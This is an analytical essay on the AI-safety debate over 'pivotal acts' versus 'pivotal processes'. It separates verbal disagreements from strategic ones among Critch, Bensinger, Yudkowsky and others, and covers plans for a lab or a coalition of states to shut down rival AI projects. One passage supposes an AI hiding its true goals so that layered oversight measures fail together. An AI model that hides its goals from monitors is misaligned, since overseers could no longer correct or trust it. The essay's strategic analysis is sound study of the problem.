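Someone who wants to know whether a measure is a pivotal act can get an answer by asking three things:

- *How many actors does it take?* The single-actor sense allows only one.
- *How large is the effect?* The original sense demands far more than the delay sense.
- *Must AI do it?* Outside the forcible-shutdown sense, this is a question of fact, about whether people could manage without AI.

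Force and consent also matter to Critch, but none of the five cases depends on them alone. Suppose two people agree that the MIRI draft would require many states but no AGI, and that it would last until researchers had solved the alignment problem. One may still call it a pivotal act and the other a pivotal process, but they expect the same things to happen.

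## Where the parties differed only in definition or connotation

Two people can agree about everything that will happen and still argue over whether to call it a pivotal act. They can check for this by restating their claims without the word "pivotal" and seeing whether they still disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends this method in his 2011 paper "Verbal Disputes". Yudkowsky had recommended it in 2008, in a LessWrong essay named after Taboo, a party game in which players describe something without using the most obvious words. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Once they stop saying "sound", one claims that the tree makes the air vibrate, the other claims that nobody hears it, and neither denies the other's claim.

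The method can fail if the replacement words are also ambiguous. People who replace "pivotal" with "safe" or "legitimate" may have to apply the method to those words too.

### Three exchanges without the word "pivotal"

"Humanity needs a pivotal act" and "the intention to carry out a pivotal act is harmful" can both be true, even though they sound opposed. With "pivotal act" in its original sense, the first means that somebody has to do something that drastically raises the odds of a good future. The second, as Critch meant it in April, means that an AGI lab does harm by planning to shut down all its competitors by force. Critch himself wants humanity to make a large change of course.

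Bensinger thinks that most of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying out a pivotal act, but he doesn't defend rash labs. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he wrote that an AGI project must first of all avoid destroying the world or reasoning that "something must be done, and this is something". He objected to Critch's posts because he thought they encouraged people to shun the idea of pivotal acts.

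The two claims would be compatible even if everyone used the forcible-shutdown sense. It could both be true that humanity needs one lab to close all the others and that every lab planning to do so makes the race more dangerous. Critch doesn't think we are in that situation, because he expects outsiders to help with regulation once they have seen what AI can do. He disagrees with the people who told him that only force would work, and they would still disagree if they all defined their terms the same way.

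In a second exchange, Critch recommended processes and Bensinger defended acts, but Bensinger was also open to processes. He called it "awesome" that Critch had brought them into the discussion. He wanted people to search the whole range of options, and if a process turned out to be the most likely to succeed, "then we should obviously go with a process".

Stated without either term, the shared claim is that people should look for ways states and companies could make the world safe together, and should use the best of them if it is more likely to work than anything one actor could do alone. Bensinger says nearly this, and Critch seems to have no reason to object. They disagree only if someone adds that nobody should plan for one actor to do it. Bensinger rejects that addition because he expects something "more local, discrete, and act-like" will be necessary. Critch would apply it to AGI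 labs, but perhaps not to every institution.

The third exchange concerns the charge that pivotal acts are violent. Bensinger answered it with an example he preferred to melting all the GPUs. Someone would use an AGI to build whole-brain emulations, then run thousands of very fast copies of their best thinkers. He thought the copies could plausibly track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened, without destroying property on a massive scale. He liked that the plan was less destructive, but he cared more that an AGI able to carry it out might be easier to align.

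Whether the example answers the charge depends on what "violent" means. It shows that a plan can aim at a drastic effect without mass destruction, but not that such a plan can avoid force in Critch's sense, because the owners of a project that the copies interrupt would presumably not have agreed to the interruption. Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers are a better example of an act without force, since they only work on alignment. Critch had not alleged violence, since *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* describes the shutdown as forcible "even if nonviolently" done.

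Bensinger's plan also resembles the AI immune system that Critch offered as an example of a pivotal outcome:

| | Critch's immune system | Bensinger's emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for dangerous AI | A network of machines | Thousands of fast copies of human thinkers |
| When they intervene | When equipment appears to be running a rogue AI | Before anything dangerous happens |
| What they do | Disable the equipment with electromagnetic pulses | Intervene locally, by means that Bensinger leaves open |
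| Who sets it up | Several states and companies, in Critch's preferred version | Whoever has the AGI that builds the emulations |

In both plans, somebody watches AI development everywhere and stops the dangerous projects. Bensinger calls his plan an act, and Critch would call his preferred version a process. The important difference is in the last row, and they could have discussed it without using either term.

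### A commenter's attempt at a paraphrase

One participant in the same thread tried to restate the whole dispute without relying on "act" or "process". As this commenter understood it, the argument had gone roughly like this:

1. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, perhaps necessarily.
2. Critch says in April that strategies with any element outside the window are not worth it.
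3. Critch says in June that some strategies lead to a pivotal outcome and stay entirely inside the window.
4. Yudkowsky replies that the AI immune system is not an example of such a strategy.

The commenter then suggested a possible reading, in which neither Critch, Yudkowsky nor any reader could currently name a strategy that would both work and stay inside the window. In a more extreme version, no such practical strategy exists.

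This paraphrase is useful because it preserves a real disagreement. Critch thinks there is an acceptable way to reach safety, and Yudkowsky doubts that Critch has described one. But the Overton window is a poor measure of what Critch finds unacceptable, because a plan can enter it without changing. Later in the thread, Bensinger asked Kulveit whether everyone could agree to push both pivotal acts and pivotal processes into the window. If they succeeded, a plan to destroy competitors' hardware would be respectable to discuss, but the competitors would still fear it. The phrase "done to people who have not agreed to it" would be closer to Critch's objections.

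### Heroes, committees and burning GPUs

People who agree on a definition can still be misled by a word's connotations. "Act" suggests a single hero and a sudden deed. In the thread under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, Kulveit complained that the term leads people to think of heroic actions, which he said are mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer. His example was a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. He granted that heroic firefighters could save a plant in some emergencies, and that a SWAT team could even have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by landing in the control room, shooting everyone and stopping the reactor safely.

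A defender of the term replied as though Kulveit had said that heroism never makes a big difference in real life, which Kulveit called a straw man. By then "heroic" was causing the same confusion as "act". Stated without either word, Kulveit's claim is that most of the reduction in risk will come from many measures that each do a part. His opponent doubted this, arguing that AGI is too new for us to learn much about it from experience with other complex systems.

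"Process" has more pleasant associations, such as committees, gradual change and the consent of everyone affected, though two labs conspiring would also be a process if we only count actors. Bensinger worried that the word would encourage plans like Rube Goldberg machines, which perform a simple task in absurdly many steps. He thought that so many steps and actors would make it harder to see which action was supposed to save the world and to spot flaws in the plan. Kulveit took this as a caricature of gradual change. Bensinger replied that he had meant complexity as a drawback that comes in degrees and might be worth accepting for a good plan.

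Bensinger had said that Kulveit was far from passing his "ITT", or ideological Turing test, in which someone describes an opponent's beliefs so well that the opponent accepts the description. Kulveit then tried, writing that Bensinger expected AI systems at some point to start working very well in fields far from their training, which was roughly the same as "discovering a core of generality". Bensinger accepted the belief but said the phrase made it sound mystical. He preferred to say that a machine that multiplies two-digit and four-digit numbers equally well can probably multiply three-digit numbers. Up to this point they differed only in tone, but Bensinger did not accept Kulveit's account of why he held the belief, and they went on arguing about that.

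Yudkowsky had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are. He referred Critch to George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which complains that governments bomb defenceless villages and call it "pacification". Yudkowsky argued that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less scary until Critch made it more specific.

The commenter who thought Critch's pulse emitters would in practice be warheads made a similar point. This commenter argued that one might as well write "ICBM" (a missile that can reach another continent) and add an asterisk explaining that it causes a pulse and only a small explosion. Critch's sentence would then have a very different tone, though the equipment would be the same.

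Blunt wording can also mislead, because a phrase like "burn all GPUs" conveys how drastic a plan is but not whether anyone proposes to carry it out. Critch had heard people talk of melting the chip factories, and some of them explained, when pressed, that of course they didn't mean it. He wrote the April post partly to discourage such ambiguous jokes, because a listener who misses the exaggeration could be badly frightened.

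One reader objected even to a milder word, "legitimate," and persuaded Critch to stop using it for regulatory efforts. The reader agreed with Critch that other people will notice and get angry if a private lab tries to stop everyone else from building AI. But to this reader, "legitimate" suggested a class of global managers who use the word to attack anything they dislike.

Critch's new wording, "a broader base of consensual actors", is better because people can check it by counting the actors and asking whether each has agreed. However, it leaves out lawful authority, which is part of what many people mean by "legitimate". A parliament that closes a laboratory by law may act legitimately in this sense even if the owners never agreed.

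### Two senses of "safer"

Critch said that a process is safer than an act. Bensinger replied that "safer" can mean either "less likely to cause a bad outcome" or "less likely to be followed by a bad outcome". His example was the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban was safer in the first sense, because it reduced the risk of a test causing harm, but in Bensinger's view leaving people without tests led to much more harm.

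He thought AGI projects could make the same mistake. Red tape and delays would make a careful project safer in the first sense, because a project that does very little causes very little harm, but might make it more dangerous in the second sense if a careless project finished first. Bensinger was mildly sceptical that giving up pivotal acts would make people safer from the projects that did so, and much more sceptical that it would make them safer from harm in general.

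Some invented numbers show how far apart the two senses can be. Suppose every plan has some chance of directly causing extinction, and that if it doesn't, somebody else's AI still might.

| Plan | Chance that the plan itself causes extinction | Chance that another AI does, if the plan has not | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab acts alone | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Several states act together, but slowly | 2% | 50% | 51% |
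| One lab acts alone, and its plan has made its rivals hurry | 10% | 50% | 55% |

With the figures in the top two rows, the states' plan is safer in the first sense and much more dangerous in the second, so two people could disagree about whether it is safer and both be right.

Critch uses the word in both senses. When he says that a process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, he seems to be thinking of the damage the plan itself might do. When he says that a lab with plans to attack its rivals will make them desperate, he is thinking of what the rivals' AIs might do, which is the second sense (the bottom row). Bensinger's distinction therefore doesn't refute that argument. Even after separating the two senses, Critch and Bensinger still have to answer the factual questions of how much faster frightened rivals would work and how much slower a group of states would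 be.

### What to do about the term

Arnold wanted people either to keep to Arbital's guarded definition or not to use the term. This would have preserved a precise meaning for anyone who needed it, but only if readers accepted a definition that a few people had written for everyone else.

The reader who gave up on the Arbital article refused to do so. They disliked its references to what "AI alignment researchers" had found and how those researchers now used the words. The reader was about 95% sure that the phrase meant half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. They called the effect "frame control", meaning roughly that a writer gets others to think within assumptions they haven't agreed to. The reader didn't suspect bad intentions, but had a policy of leaving after noticing this several times.

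Arnold thought this was an overreaction. He agreed that the article contained some frame control, but said it is fairly common and not automatically bad. Yudkowsky had been writing a sort of textbook for a community he hoped to build, on a website that never got past its test phase. Arnold had reposted the article for LessWrong's readers. The term existed only because Yudkowsky thought the concept was important, so Arnold found it very strange to refuse to learn what Yudkowsky meant by it.

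Each of them had a point. The reader was right to suspect that the claims about usage came from only a few people, since Bensinger had made the 2021 revision himself. But anyone who wants to answer Yudkowsky has to know what he means, even if they find him rude. Another commenter proposed a compromise: writers would ask people not to use a term in a certain way, and to pass the request on, instead of calling that use discourteous.

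Kulveit would have dropped the term. He thought it was an example of what the writer David Chapman calls a wrong-way reduction, in which someone replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve. It is easier to imagine tiny robots destroying GPUs than to think about everything that affects AI risk, but the robots might be harder to achieve. Arnold didn't necessarily disagree, but he wanted to keep asking whether a plan would get humanity out of the acute risk period. Kulveit accepted that there was value in asking "what's the implied safe end here", and people can ask that without using the term.

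The commenter who suggested "gigayear benefit" thought it was too late to rename pivotal acts, but proposed that people discuss future concepts under an obviously temporary name, such as "foo", until they settle on a definition, and then base the permanent name on that definition. Someone else liked "gigayear impact". One person warned in reply that people will use even oddly specific jargon loosely to sound clever, although they will find it harder to claim that they misunderstood it. Another objection was that acronyms soon become cluttered and hard to tell apart.

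The name "gigayear impact" repeats a fault in the definition it was made from. It refers to the billion-year difference, but Yudkowsky's examples depend on a drastic rise in the probability of a win. An impact can also be bad, so the name would bring back the confusion that Bensinger removed in 2021.

According to Bensinger, MIRI used to call its subject "Friendly AI", a term meant to cover the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to aim. But "Friendly" suggested the problem was only about giving an AI good values, so MIRI worked with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to introduce "AI alignment". The new term sounded more neutral, but Russell, and later Christiano, wanted it to mean something else, and people ended up with what Bensinger calls a "messy patchwork of different definitions".

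Bensinger has basically given up on getting everyone to use "alignment" in one way. He now recommends that writers specify, when the difference matters, whether they mean "intent alignment" (what an AI is trying to do) or "outcome alignment" (what results from it). Another commenter on Arnold's post had proposed the same remedy, using more words, for "pivotal act". Writers have to do this again in every new discussion, but it works even if nobody else cooperates, whereas guarding, dropping or renaming a term helps only if most people go along.

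### One sentence, written out

"Humanity needs a pivotal act" doesn't say who should act, whether anyone else has to agree, how fast it must happen, whether AI does the work or how large the effect must be. One way to fill in all five, with invented figures, is this: *the first project to build a trustworthy AGI must use it, within six months and without its rivals' consent, to raise humanity's chance of a good future from 5% to 50%.*

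Critch would object to this sentence mainly because of the words "without its rivals' consent". If we replace them with "under a mandate from the major governments and with its rivals' consent", the rivals have much less to fear, though Critch would still worry about giving so much power to one AGI. Yudkowsky might reply that no such mandate will arrive in time. But someone using Arbital's definition could shorten either version to "humanity needs a pivotal act".

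## Where the parties disagreed about strategy

Yudkowsky doubts that the major governments would agree on a mandate in time. Better definitions can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on what governments will do. The parties also disagreed on four other points of this kind: whether a lab does harm just by planning to act alone, whether many small improvements could make humanity safe, whether a group of states could avoid coercion, and whether people should discourage talk of pivotal acts.

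### Can governments be brought to act?

Critch expects AI companies to win over influential outsiders by showing them what AI can already do, well before anyone has AGI. Wentworth replied in April 2022 that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of proposed rules and frightening results. In this research, scientists alter a virus or other infectious agent so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts, often to prepare for natural outbreaks. Wentworth asked why demonstrations of AI would lead governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI.

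He thought pathogens were the easier case, since everybody knows what a plague is and no huge industry profits from the experiments. He expected the worst problems with AI to be hard for people to notice. Yudkowsky made the same comparison when he dismissed Critch's Idea A, the emergency power to destroy hardware, as obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, which he said should be "vastly simpler".

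The history up to 2022 mostly supports them. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how US officials summoned the virologist Michael Imperiale to Maryland in early 2012 and handed him drafts of two papers about attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among humans. A foreign government considered one draft too risky to post or email. The episode clearly demonstrated the danger. The US government did pause funding for some experiments of this kind in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, but it lifted the pause in December 2017.

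It has since gone further. In an executive order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), President Trump told officials to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until they had written a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days but took 441. It prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment that could do serious harm to society, including making an agent more transmissible and recreating an extinct one (United States Government, 2026). A researcher or institution that fails to report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such research, welcomes the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and notes that it covers experiments like the ones that made bird flu research controversial.

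This is still only a partial ban. According to a footnote in the policy, the government would need a new law to stop all such research in the United States. Laboratories without federal money may continue, though the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar oversight. Other countries may continue too.

Some supporters of strict rules also doubt that the policy is well targeted. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the controversy, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of tighter oversight, warns in the article that the policy could be too lax or too strict. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a society of microbiologists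 objects that the broad prohibitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

So anyone who treated the situation in 2022 as permanent should now admit that governments can act against dangerous research. But Critch's plan requires governments to respond to demonstrations, and fourteen years passed between the bird flu drafts and the new policy. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that scientists kept the debate among themselves until Covid. A pandemic that many people blamed on a laboratory seems to have influenced the government more than the drafts did. If governments restrict AI only after a disaster, Critch's plan works only if humanity survives the first disaster.

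A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* suggested how someone could prepare for that. The commenter wrote that shocks may change politicians' priorities, though they don't make politicians smarter. Someone who already knew the officials at the Food and Drug Administration, and had vaccine factories and trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get quick approval when Covid arrived. Similarly, demonstrations and draft laws for AI might achieve little until there is an accident, and a great deal afterward.

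The agreement to ban CFCs, the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. Chemists first warned of the danger in 1974, scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Once the damage had been measured and was no longer just a theory, governments took two years to agree on a treaty, and they did so without waiting for mass deaths. This is probably the best historical case for Critch's view. A LessWrong commenter who was pessimistic about an AI treaty recalled that agreement took 13 years from the discovery of the hole, but that is the time from the first warning. The commenter also argued that AI is harder because its benefits are large, many actors compete to build it, cheating is difficult to detect and nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous.

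Governments also took some first steps on AI in 2026. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord that Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making it binding. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies set dates:

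- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that keep its models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board is to meet and review compliance.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

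None of these measures stops anyone from building AGI. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore audit findings it dislikes, and the two governments are talking but have not yet agreed to limit anything. Critch predicted that outsiders would start to help, and they have, but governments are still very far from jointly preventing dangerous AI, which is what Wentworth asked for. The most useful evidence would be a binding limit that governments adopt before a disaster.

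### Does the intention do harm before the act?

Critch thinks a lab that plans to shut down its rivals by force will cause trouble long before it has an AGI. He describes several ways this could happen:

- The lab has to hire people who will accept a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the lab itself, in pursuit of some other idea of the greater good.
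- Other institutions stop wanting to work with the lab. Trust also breaks down inside it, because the feeling of "us against the world" weakens as the team grows, and employees begin to suspect new colleagues with ordinary opinions of being ready to betray the plan.
- Rival companies race harder. They want to keep some control over the future, and each wants to apply its own theory of how to make AI safe.
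- Rivals become afraid. Staff who change jobs carry word of the plan to other companies, where people may fear for their own safety as well as their hardware, since an attack on machines could go wrong and injure them.

Critch adds that if the lab does get a powerful technology, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. He doesn't give an example of a lab where these predictions came true. They are plausible because they require only ordinary human reactions, but nobody has measured how much harm those reactions would do.

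Wentworth did not deny that such plans cause problems, but he wanted Critch to compare those problems with the ones a joint act by governments would cause. He thought aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how other actors would react.

Taken literally, Wentworth's claim implies that the joint route has at most a 1% chance of success, because two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100 and no probability exceeds 100%. Anyone who gives governments a 10% chance of succeeding has to reject the claim, however easy they think it would be for a lab to act alone. His view of intentions therefore depends heavily on the first disagreement.

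His comparison also leaves out futures in which humanity survives without either kind of act, for example because alignment turns out to be easy. In an invented example, a lab's plan has a 2% chance of working, but the fear it causes reduces humanity's chance of surviving in any other way by a quarter.

| Chance of surviving without the plan | Chance of surviving by other means if the lab has the plan | Total chance of surviving with the plan |
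|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 0.75% | 2.7% |

The plan makes extinction more likely in the top row but nearly triples humanity's chances of survival in the bottom row, even though its side effects are the same. Two people could therefore agree with everything Critch says about hiring, racing and fear, and still disagree about whether a lab should have such a plan, because one of them thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed without it. Kulveit similarly thought, in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, that people who consider doom very likely may favour acts that widen the range of outcomes, while people who are slightly more optimistic find such acts much less appealing.

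A commenter with experience of building hardware and software systems also challenged Wentworth's claim, doubting that one lab could carry out a pivotal act at all. The commenter's best example was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. It probably took two states to build, and its makers knew exactly which machines they were attacking, yet by the best estimate it destroyed only about 10% of the centrifuges. A pivotal act against every AI project would have to succeed against many different systems, including spare parts in storage and offline backups.

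The commenter also estimated that thinking of a solution took less than 1% of the engineering effort in every system they had worked on. The rest went into building it, finding out why it didn't work and trying again. An AGI might design tiny machines in an afternoon, but its operators would still need new factories, and technicians would talk about the project in bars. The operators would also need electronic parts, which at the time took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, or sometimes a year.

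One reply was that the machines could be more like living things, which copy themselves from simple, abundant ingredients. The commenter agreed that this would be elegant, but said somebody would still have to build the first one. That answer works against plans that assume an AGI can skip construction, but it is weaker against biological methods, where the first copy might be small and existing laboratories might be able to make it.

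Scott Alexander took a middle position. His norm was that a good person who happens to be able to carry out a pivotal act should do it, but he agreed that founding a company for that purpose was not necessarily a good idea. Someone with an AI capable of such an act would know that AGI had arrived, that other projects were probably close behind, and that existing regulation had failed to stop their own project and so might not stop anyone else's.

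Alexander thought this norm need not speed up the race. He argued that people who want to seize power will ignore norms anyway, and that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to win. The norm would help with some of Critch's problems, since the lab would not have to recruit people for an attack. But rivals can't easily tell which labs are run by good people. If everyone knew the leading lab was supposed to shut down the others, rivals would have reason to fear whichever lab was ahead, even one that had never discussed the idea.

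He took the risk of rash action more seriously, but thought a team could compare the danger of using its AI now with the danger of waiting. He asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased in that comparison. Critch had suggested one, that staff who had prepared for years to make a difference would feel pressure to act. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe another in a 2016 paper on the "unilateralist's curse". When any of several groups can act alone, the one that acts tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger. If five labs each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that their AI was safe to use, the chance that at least one made the mistake would be 41%.

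A commenter on the June post thought a lab's intentions hardly matter, because a lab with an aligned AGI could ask it whether to act unilaterally, and the AGI would persuade the lab to make the right choice. Rivals could predict this, so the lab's earlier attitude should not affect the race. This argument assumes that the AGI is aligned and that rivals believe it will be. The harms Critch describes arise years earlier, when rivals have only the lab's stated plans to go on.

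Arnold accepted much of both arguments. He found Wentworth persuasive on how hard it is to regulate anything usefully, even in comparatively easy cases. But he noted that this doesn't contradict Critch, because building an organisation capable of a unilateral act could also be really hard, and the attempt could create enemies and make people fearful. He felt something was off when people all agreed that the problem was nearly impossible, yet each thought everyone else's ideas were more impossible than their own. Wentworth welcomed the distinction and said it was at least coherent to hold that regulating AI is hard but necessary because a unilateral act would be bad, though he did not say he agreed.

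### Do small changes add up?

Kulveit thinks most safety comes from many partial measures, as in a nuclear power plant. He applies this to what he calls "steering forces", such as profit, professional culture or a useful mathematical theory. He suggests choosing a direction for AI development, asking which kinds of force could push it that way, and then looking for people or institutions able to exert them. He also challenges others to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years, because he suspects the category doesn't describe how large changes usually happen.

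In reply to Kulveit's remark about widening the range of outcomes, Bensinger compared a pivotal act to a very specific key that opens a very specific lock. He doesn't see it as a desperate gamble by people who want to roll the dice again. He thinks reaching a good outcome is a highly constrained problem that requires people to do many specific things.

The two comparisons imply different arithmetic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% risk of catastrophe and people adopt twenty independent measures, such as audits, better security and reporting rules. Each removes 5% of whatever risk remains, so the final risk is 50% × 0.95²⁰, or about 18%. The first measure lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points and the last by less than one, so none of them is pivotal alone. Together they lower it by 32 points, which could reasonably count as a drastic improvement.

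The result in this example depends heavily on the measures being independent. Suppose instead that they all rely on people being able to see what an AI is really trying to do, and that there is a 30% chance the AI can hide this. If it can, none of the measures helps and the risk stays at 50%.

| Number of measures | Risk if they are independent | Risk if they share a 30% chance of failing together |
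|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| 20 | 17.9% | 27.5% |
| 40 | 6.4% | 19.5% |
| Any number | Can fall as close to zero as people like | Never falls below 15% |

Beyond a certain point, another measure of the same kind barely lowers the risk. With twenty measures in place, a reliable way to detect the AI's deception would lower the risk from 27.5% to 17.9%, a drop almost four times as large as the one from the first ordinary measure in the independent case. Someone who believes in small changes should therefore spend much of their effort looking for failures that several measures share.

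Nuclear engineers worry about shared failures too. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators that were supposed to protect the reactors from a loss of power. Independent layers of defence are harder to achieve in AI than in a power plant, because an AI with its own goals might study the defences to find a way past the next layer.

The lock is an even harder problem. Suppose ten separate things must all go right, and each has a 50% chance. The chance that all ten do is about 0.1%. Raising each chance to 55% increases the total only to about 0.25%, while raising each to 95% increases it to about 60%. If humanity's situation is like this, modest progress on everything leaves it almost as badly off as before.

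The lock comparison explains why vague improvements might fail and why a plan has to be exactly right, but not why a single actor would have to carry it out, since ten people could each cut one notch of a key. To support that claim, Bensinger relies on a further belief, that AGI will be a sudden and dangerous change and people will have to respond fast.

Kulveit suspected that this belief came from a general expectation of sharp jumps. He noticed that people at MIRI expect jumps in how AI systems work and in what they can do, and a sharp turn towards safety if things go well. He thought these beliefs went together more often than separate arguments would explain. Bensinger denied having any general rule about jumps. He said that an invention goes from not working to working, and that nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. In his view, the need for an act follows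 from two beliefs about AGI in particular, that it is an invention and that general intelligence is powerful.

He added that how often history has changed gradually is irrelevant if humanity has to choose between a pivotal act and death. This is correct, but it doesn't show that humanity faces that choice. Kulveit's evidence from other complex systems is relevant to how likely that choice is to arise. We could also learn from how AI develops. If each generation of systems fails in ways that help people secure the next, small measures have more time to accumulate.

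### Can a group of states avoid coercion?

Yudkowsky asked what would happen to countries that refused to let the AI immune system monitor their computers. He also asked whether, to minimise civilian casualties, AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. The questions were sarcastic, but the argument behind them is serious. A system that reliably stops every rogue AI has to cover every powerful computer. Some governments will refuse, and somebody then has to force them to comply or leave their computers unmonitored.

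Critch could answer that most governments would join because they want to survive, and that the rest could be bribed or cut off from supplies, starting with AI chips under the MIRI draft. How strong this answer is depends on how many holdouts the system can tolerate. Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The world survived these failures because a few more nuclear states do not automatically destroy it, but if Yudkowsky is right about AGI, a single determined holdout with enough chips could eventually do so.

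The new American policy on pathogens illustrates the drawback of avoiding force. The United States will no longer pay for life-science research in what it calls countries of concern. This coerces nobody abroad, but those countries can still fund the research themselves.

Verification causes a similar problem, because a rule that needs less intrusive monitoring may need more pressure to get it adopted. The LessWrong commenter who brought up CFCs thought it would be very hard to check that nobody was doing AI research. A ban on making AI chips might be easier to check, but it would create many more opponents and require all the relevant governments to agree.

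So a multi-state route could probably avoid much of the coercion, but not all of it. Critch seems to accept this, since the emergencies he considers include a reckless nation, and even ordinary regulation relies on courts and police. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether force used under shared rules would be much less dangerous than force used by one lab.

There is good reason to think it would, because a country that can read the rules and admit inspectors has a way to avoid an attack, while a company that hears rumours of a rival's secret plan doesn't know what would satisfy the rival, or whether anything would. But this is less reassuring if a coalition threatens countries that had no say in its rules. Those countries might race in secret, as Critch expects frightened labs to do.

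Wentworth was less troubled by the lack of consent. One commenter had compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. Wentworth thought a better comparison was a harmless virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He said one should obviously release it if it worked as advertised. Getting it approved and distributed through the medical system would take at least ten years, and he asked how many people die of viruses in that time.

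His example is persuasive partly because he assumes that the virus works. Critch's concern about deceptive AI is a reason to doubt that assumption, and approval procedures exist partly to test such claims. But some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone were certain that the virus was safe, because a person who thinks people have a right to decide what enters their bodies could still refuse to release it without asking them.

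### Should people discourage the idea?

Bensinger feared that Critch's posts would stigmatize pivotal acts, and argued that Critch should oppose that stigma even if he doubts that an act will be necessary. Suppose Critch believes that humanity probably won't need a pivotal act, but that there is a 10% chance it will, and that many people already misunderstand such acts as villainous. Bensinger said that he should then both promote processes and try to make acts easier to discuss, so that humanity is prepared whether or not it needs an act.

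He also worried that, without open discussion, a lab might find itself with an AGI and improvise a drastic plan at the last minute, instead of drawing on decades of careful argument about probabilities and fallback plans. He suspected that most people who believed in pivotal acts were already keeping quiet because they didn't expect a scholarly discussion. He thought people were distorting what they said about AGI in the same direction, towards whatever sounded normal, which gave listeners a false picture.

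Critch was thinking about how people at AI companies and in government would hear talk of pivotal acts. They can't easily tell someone analysing an attack from someone recommending it, especially when others joke about melting chip factories. A commenter on the June post added that AI safety researchers need a cooperative relationship with AI decision-makers, and that planning a pivotal act works against this. On the EA Forum, another reader said that urging labs to act unilaterally, when one has little influence over them, could be "the worst of both worlds", because it harms voice and isn't especially useful.

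Critch asked people to joke less ambiguously, and he thought that humanity shouldn't advocate for one actor to make the whole change alone. He didn't ask people to stop studying the subject, and someone could accept both points and still publish a careful paper on when a unilateral act would be justified. However, calling the people who would carry out such an act "villains" makes people less likely to want to write that paper, so Bensinger's complaint has some force against Critch's choice of words.

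Kulveit thought that on LessWrong the stigma instead attached to gentler proposals, which people dismissed as unworkable or too optimistic. He thought the wider world might well view many proposals for pivotal acts with suspicion if it paid more attention. He wanted LessWrong to spend more time on "boring" solutions that much of the world could agree on, and the general public to hear about stranger possibilities.

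Critch put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2% to 5%. Bensinger gave processes about the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved. He proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's approach seriously while stating its own low estimate of that approach's chances. This would be fair to both sides, but it would not remove Critch's worry, because a frightened competitor may remember that a respected researcher discussed destroying its hardware and forget the low estimate.

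Whether open discussion is worth that risk depends on how likely humanity is to need a pivotal act. At 10%, the figure Bensinger supposed for Critch, discussion is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival in worlds that need an act by at least nine times as much as it lowers it in worlds that don't. At 90%, it is worthwhile even if the increase is only a ninth as large as the decrease. Neither Bensinger nor Critch estimated the size of either effect.
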